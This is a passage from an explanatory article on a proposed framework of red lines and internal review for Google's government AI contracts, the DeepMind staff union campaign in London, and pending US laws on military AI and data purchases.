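Turner has since reworded the 25-page draft to suit any company that sells both cloud services and AI, and published it as *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*. The published version covers sales to any government body that can watch people, detain them or use force against them, from the Pentagon to a town police department. The version he showed Google covered only the Fourteen Eyes, a group of Western countries that share intelligence.

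Standard 1 bars the company's AI from any system that selects and attacks targets, unless an identifiable person makes an independent judgement about each attack. Having an officer click "approve" isn't enough. A system that produces recommendations faster than people can properly assess them fails the standard, even with a human nominally in charge. This is stricter than a ban on fully autonomous weapons, which arguably allows systems whose operator only glances at each target. Turner set no minimum time per decision; reviewers would instead weigh factors such as the number of recommendations per officer and the quality of the information.

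He also wrote an exception for the problem Amodei and Michael argued about. It allows automatic defences to shoot down missiles and drones already in flight towards the people or places being protected, but not to attack the launch site.

Standard 2 prohibits using bulk data to produce profiles, threat assessments or risk scores of people whom nobody has already singled out for investigation based on facts specific to them. This closes several gaps that critics found in OpenAI's contract. It covers all data that enters the system, including purchased data, however the agency defines "collection". Analysts who come across Americans' records while pursuing foreigners still need a judge's approval for each American they analyse. Foreigners abroad get less protection. In an active war zone, the military could use the AI to pick out previously unknown people, as long as any attack on them met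 Standard 1.

### The review body

Seven senior employees would judge contracts against these standards. Google's chief scientist would appoint them all, with at least four from AI research, two from the teams that sell or install AI for governments, and one from another field, such as the law of war. The two members from the cloud business would therefore be a minority, and they would have to stand aside from deals that their own teams had negotiated. Two or three members would hold Top Secret clearances, read the classified papers and give the others an unclassified summary.

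The proposed review body couldn't block a contract. Leaders could overrule it as often as they liked, but a yearly report to the company's AI staff would show how many times they had.

### One contract from submission to overruling

Suppose a military command wants to use Gemini to search phone location records, bought from a broker, that cover a border region where the United States isn't at war. Gemini would list 300 people a day whose movements resemble those of weapons smugglers, and three officers would decide which names to pass on for air strikes. The table shows how the contract would move through Turner's process with the longest delays he allows.

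| Business day | What happens | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The sales team submits complete papers, and a research member decides that the standards may apply | The team can't sign first and explain later |
| 10 | The body issues a written hold | If the body did nothing, the contract could go ahead |
| 20 | The body finds a breach of Standard 2 | The objection is on record, with reasons |
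| 22 | The chief scientist receives the finding | A senior executive can't claim ignorance |
| 24 | The chief scientist refers it to the chief executive | Nobody in the cloud business can approve the deal |
| No deadline | The chief executive overrules the finding in writing | One person is clearly responsible |
| Next yearly report | The count of overrulings rises by one | AI staff learn that it happened, but not which contract it was |

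The breach of Standard 2 is fairly clear, because nobody had identified these people before Gemini listed them. Standard 1 is harder to apply. Three officers working eight hours each would have 4.8 minutes per name (3 × 480 / 300). That may be enough for a simple case but far too little for a doubtful one.

Turner says he capped delays at ten days, but with the extension and the referrals, this contract would wait almost five weeks, plus however long the chief executive took. Ordinary contracts for things like translation or logistics could start at once, with a check within 15 business days.

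The draft is inconsistent about when the chief executive's explanation is due. One clause stops the contract from proceeding until a leader has written the explanation, but another gives leaders 30 days to write it. Turner may have meant the first clause for new contracts and the second for existing ones, but a company that wanted to proceed quickly could cite the 30-day clause for both.

The body could also send its objection to Alphabet's board, though probably not in this case. A finding under Standard 2 needs six of the seven members' votes, compared with five under Standard 1. The two cloud members can therefore keep any surveillance finding from the board if both vote against it or stand aside. Turner may not have worried much about this, because he included the right to go to the board partly as something he could give up in negotiations.

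If the chief executive overruled a finding under Standard 2, an engineer assigned to the project could ask for its status and would learn of the overruling within ten business days. The company could not then make the engineer continue working on the project, and this is the provision that would matter most to an individual.

### Where the draft is weak

Turner's plan gives the chief scientist lasting power over the review body, although he argues that it relies on the chief scientist only until the seats are filled. The chief scientist can dismiss a member at any time by explaining the decision in writing to the other members, and appoints new members as the two-year terms run out. An unsympathetic chief scientist could therefore replace most of the body within a couple of years.

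Under the draft, if the chief scientist leaves, as Dean did in August, the review body's chair would take over the appointments and staff would hear about it within a week. It isn't clear whether the power to make them would return to a new chief scientist.

Because the body only advises, its influence depends on how staff react to the yearly report. Turner's process would make staff more likely to notice when the body is overruled, but it wouldn't increase what Google would lose if they objected. Google's staff also had much less leverage in 2026 than in 2018. Turner accepts that the process would add friction rather than prevent bad contracts. To make the body hard to remove quietly, he would require Google to give AI staff 30 days' notice before weakening or dissolving it, and to reveal any unresolved findings. Google gave staff no such notice before it deleted its weapons ban in 2025.

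The public would learn nothing directly, because the yearly report is internal. A company lawyer would attend every discussion so that Google could claim legal privilege over the findings. Turner presents this as an advantage for Google. He cites a 2026 appeals court ruling that upheld a $42 million verdict against the contractor CACI over torture at Abu Ghraib prison, and argues that a record of careful review would help a company defend itself against a similar claim. But courts don't treat a conversation as privileged just because a lawyer was in the room. A finding that the chief executive had read and overruled would also help the other side's lawyers, so Google's own lawyers might reasonably prefer that nobody write it.

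The customer is the biggest obstacle. If an agency insists on "any lawful use", Turner proposes that Google demand the legal memoranda explaining why the intended uses are lawful, and a neutral party to check compliance. Governments rarely share such legal advice with suppliers. He would also allow work related to either standard only if Google could monitor the system and suspend it within 72 hours. On networks cut off from Google, he would let the military use only narrow models for tasks such as translation, with other abilities removed as far as possible.

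These conditions rule out much of what Google agreed to in April. They are also firmer than the rest of the plan, because nobody could remove the monitoring without the review body's approval.

Turner wanted Google to walk away if the Pentagon refused these conditions, but that has since become riskier. After the D.C. Circuit's September ruling, a supplier that could suspend a military system within 72 hours would be an easier target for a supply chain risk designation than Anthropic was. Turner would have the chief scientist and chief executive decide whether to suspend a system, and would let them choose a milder restriction if a sudden cut-off endangered people. That probably wouldn't reassure Michael, who feared losing Claude in the middle of a raid.

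Turner wanted the 25 pages to let Dean ask for specific terms, which Google would hardly need if it was going to refuse the Pentagon anyway. He argues that an executive who simply asked Pichai not to sign a bad deal would probably get a bad deal with better-looking wording.

### How senior staff handled the draft

After Dean didn't take up the idea, Turner sent the draft to Hassabis on 1 April. Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. By Turner's account, they read his message and didn't reply. When he reminded them, one referred him to more junior colleagues, who seemed enthusiastic but said an answer would take months. Turner went back to the senior staff, pointed out that the Pentagon could press for a deal at any time, and offered to fly from San Francisco to London to answer questions. He again got no answer, and Google signed one on 27 April.

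Only Turner has described these exchanges publicly, and he acknowledges that the policy staff may have had a good reason he didn't know about. Their silence is weak evidence about the draft's quality, and an expert on the law of AI in warfare had told Turner the draft was "actually pretty good". The episode shows how easily a proposal can lapse when nobody has a deadline for answering it. Hassabis had asked for an evaluation and, as far as Turner knows, never received one.

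### The union campaign in London

The London campaign relies on the support of many employees rather than one well-placed executive. DeepMind employees who belonged to the Communication Workers Union (CWU) voted 98 percent in favor of seeking recognition, under which Google would negotiate with the union as the staff's representative. CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) dates the vote to May, while other accounts put it in April. Only union members voted (Fortune, 2026), and CWU's announcement gives neither the number of members nor the turnout, so the 98 percent could represent a few dozen people or several hundred.

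The union and its partner, Unite, then wrote to management and gave Google ten working days to recognise them or agree to mediated talks before they began a formal legal process (Computer Weekly, 2026). On 19 May Google refused recognition but offered talks through Acas, Britain's state-backed conciliation service. According to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026), this opened a period of 20 working days, which the two sides could extend. If the talks failed, the unions could go to the Central Arbitration Committee, an independent body that can order an employer to recognise a union.

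By 1 December Google still hadn't recognised the unions, so it had no legal duty to bargain with them. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, reported that a vote covering about 1,200 London staff would happen soon. The unions need only more yes votes than no votes, because the Employment Rights Act 2025 dropped the condition that at least 40 percent of the whole group, here 480 people, must vote yes. If 600 staff vote, 301 yes votes are enough. The organisers hope more than half the office will take part, presumably because Google could more easily dismiss a union that few people had voted for.

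Recognition can be slow, and unions sometimes lose. The Central Arbitration Committee's *Recognition Decision* (2026) records that CWU applied in May 2025 to represent staff at an Apple shop in Cambridge and lost in June 2026. Employers and unions may also disagree about which staff the union should represent. Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026) describes how the Wikimedia Foundation's staff in Britain, whom CWU's technology branch also represents, had to go to a hearing in October after talks broke down over whether to include managers. The same question could affect the result at DeepMind, where many senior researchers also lead teams.

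### What UK law would make Google discuss

The campaigners want an independent ethics body, protection for whistleblowers and a right to refuse work on moral grounds. UK law wouldn't oblige Google to bargain over any of these. When the Central Arbitration Committee orders recognition under the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992, the employer only has to negotiate over pay, hours and holidays, and it doesn't have to reach an agreement.

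Steinhorn reports that DeepMind's management makes this argument. Management is right about its legal duty, but it is free to negotiate about ethics. The unions' formal requests are also narrow. AFP's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) quotes Google as declining to bargain on "pay, hours and holiday", and Unite's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK*, part of a separate campaign across the company's British workforce, seeks bargaining on the same three subjects. Recognition would therefore give the unions a regular meeting with management, where they could raise the ethical demands but not insist on them.

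An ethics body would be the hardest of the three to secure. British courts presume that an agreement between a union and an employer isn't legally binding unless it states in writing that it is. Google could sign an agreement to create the body and later abolish it, and the unions would probably have no legal claim. The campaigners have also published far less detail than Turner on who would sit on such a body or what it could see.

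UK law already protects workers who report crimes, breaches of legal duties or dangers to health and safety through the proper channels, and no contract can take that protection away. But it doesn't protect employees who report a lawful military contract only because they think it is immoral, or employees who break the Official Secrets Act by disclosing something.

DeepMind's contracts make this gap more important. Sofia Liguori, the engineer who resigned in October and had been active in the union campaign, published an agreement that bars researchers for life from disparaging the company. She told Steinhorn she had found no other frontier lab with such a restrictive clause. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that staff had also complained about limits on what they could say. Steinhorn reports that the company is now looking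 at changing existing contracts. If it does, Liguori's resignation and the publicity around it will have achieved a change in an area that union recognition doesn't cover.

A right to refuse work seems the most achievable demand, because Google could write it into each employee's contract, where a court could enforce it. It would be useful for a project with an obvious purpose, such as the drone swarm contest, but much less useful for Gemini. An engineer who makes the model better at reading maps improves it for both hikers and people planning air strikes, and can't refuse only the second kind of work. Google could also give any work an employee refused to somebody else.

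If staff ever strike, their legal protection may depend on what they demand. British law protects strikes over terms of employment but not political ones. In 1977 BBC technicians threatened to stop the broadcast of a football final to South Africa in protest at apartheid, and the Court of Appeal ruled that this wasn't a trade dispute. Lord Denning suggested that it might have been one if they had asked for a contract term excusing them from such broadcasts. Later judges doubted that a union could turn a political dispute into an employment one so easily. A strike for a right to refuse military work would still be legally safer than one to make Google cancel its Pentagon agreement.

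Liguori thinks AI companies "cannot afford strikes", though she told Steinhorn that the staff weren't close to one. Gemini would keep running without its researchers for a while, but a long strike could delay the next version. Google was already losing senior people to its rivals.

### A law for every supplier

Even if Google accepted everything that Turner and the unions want, the Pentagon could buy from OpenAI or xAI. A law could bind all these companies and the Pentagon. It would also work through existing contracts. If Congress made it illegal to profile Americans from bought data, that would no longer be a "lawful use", and nobody would have to renegotiate the contracts. The Pentagon also could not easily punish a supplier for insisting on a limit that Congress had written.

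Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced such a bill, the AI Guardrails Act, in March 2026. It would stop the Pentagon from letting autonomous weapons kill without human authorisation, using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, or using AI to launch nuclear weapons. The first two prohibitions are close to the limits Anthropic had just refused to drop. When Google signed in April, Axios described Congress as stalled on military AI. The bill has not become law, and it will lapse if it hasn't passed by the time the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

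Congress has come closer to acting on government purchases of data. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act 219 to 199. It would have stopped police and intelligence agencies from buying records they would otherwise need a court's permission to obtain, but the Senate never voted on it. Another bill, Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, has bipartisan support and has been pending since May 2025. It would protect staff at AI companies who report illegal conduct or serious dangers, but would do little for researchers employed in London.

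A law would still need someone to enforce it. In 2013 the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a government surveillance programme because the people suing couldn't show that the government had intercepted their communications. Someone secretly profiled by an AI model would have the same difficulty. Inspectors general and the congressional intelligence committees can demand classified records that no company reviewer could see, so they are better placed to find violations if they investigate.

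Turner designed his standards to be replaced by legislation, but only if it sets binding rules with independent enforcement. The chief scientist and five of the seven reviewers would also have to agree that the law was at least as strict as the standards. A statute that only repeated the Pentagon's requirement for "appropriate levels" of human judgement wouldn't qualify.
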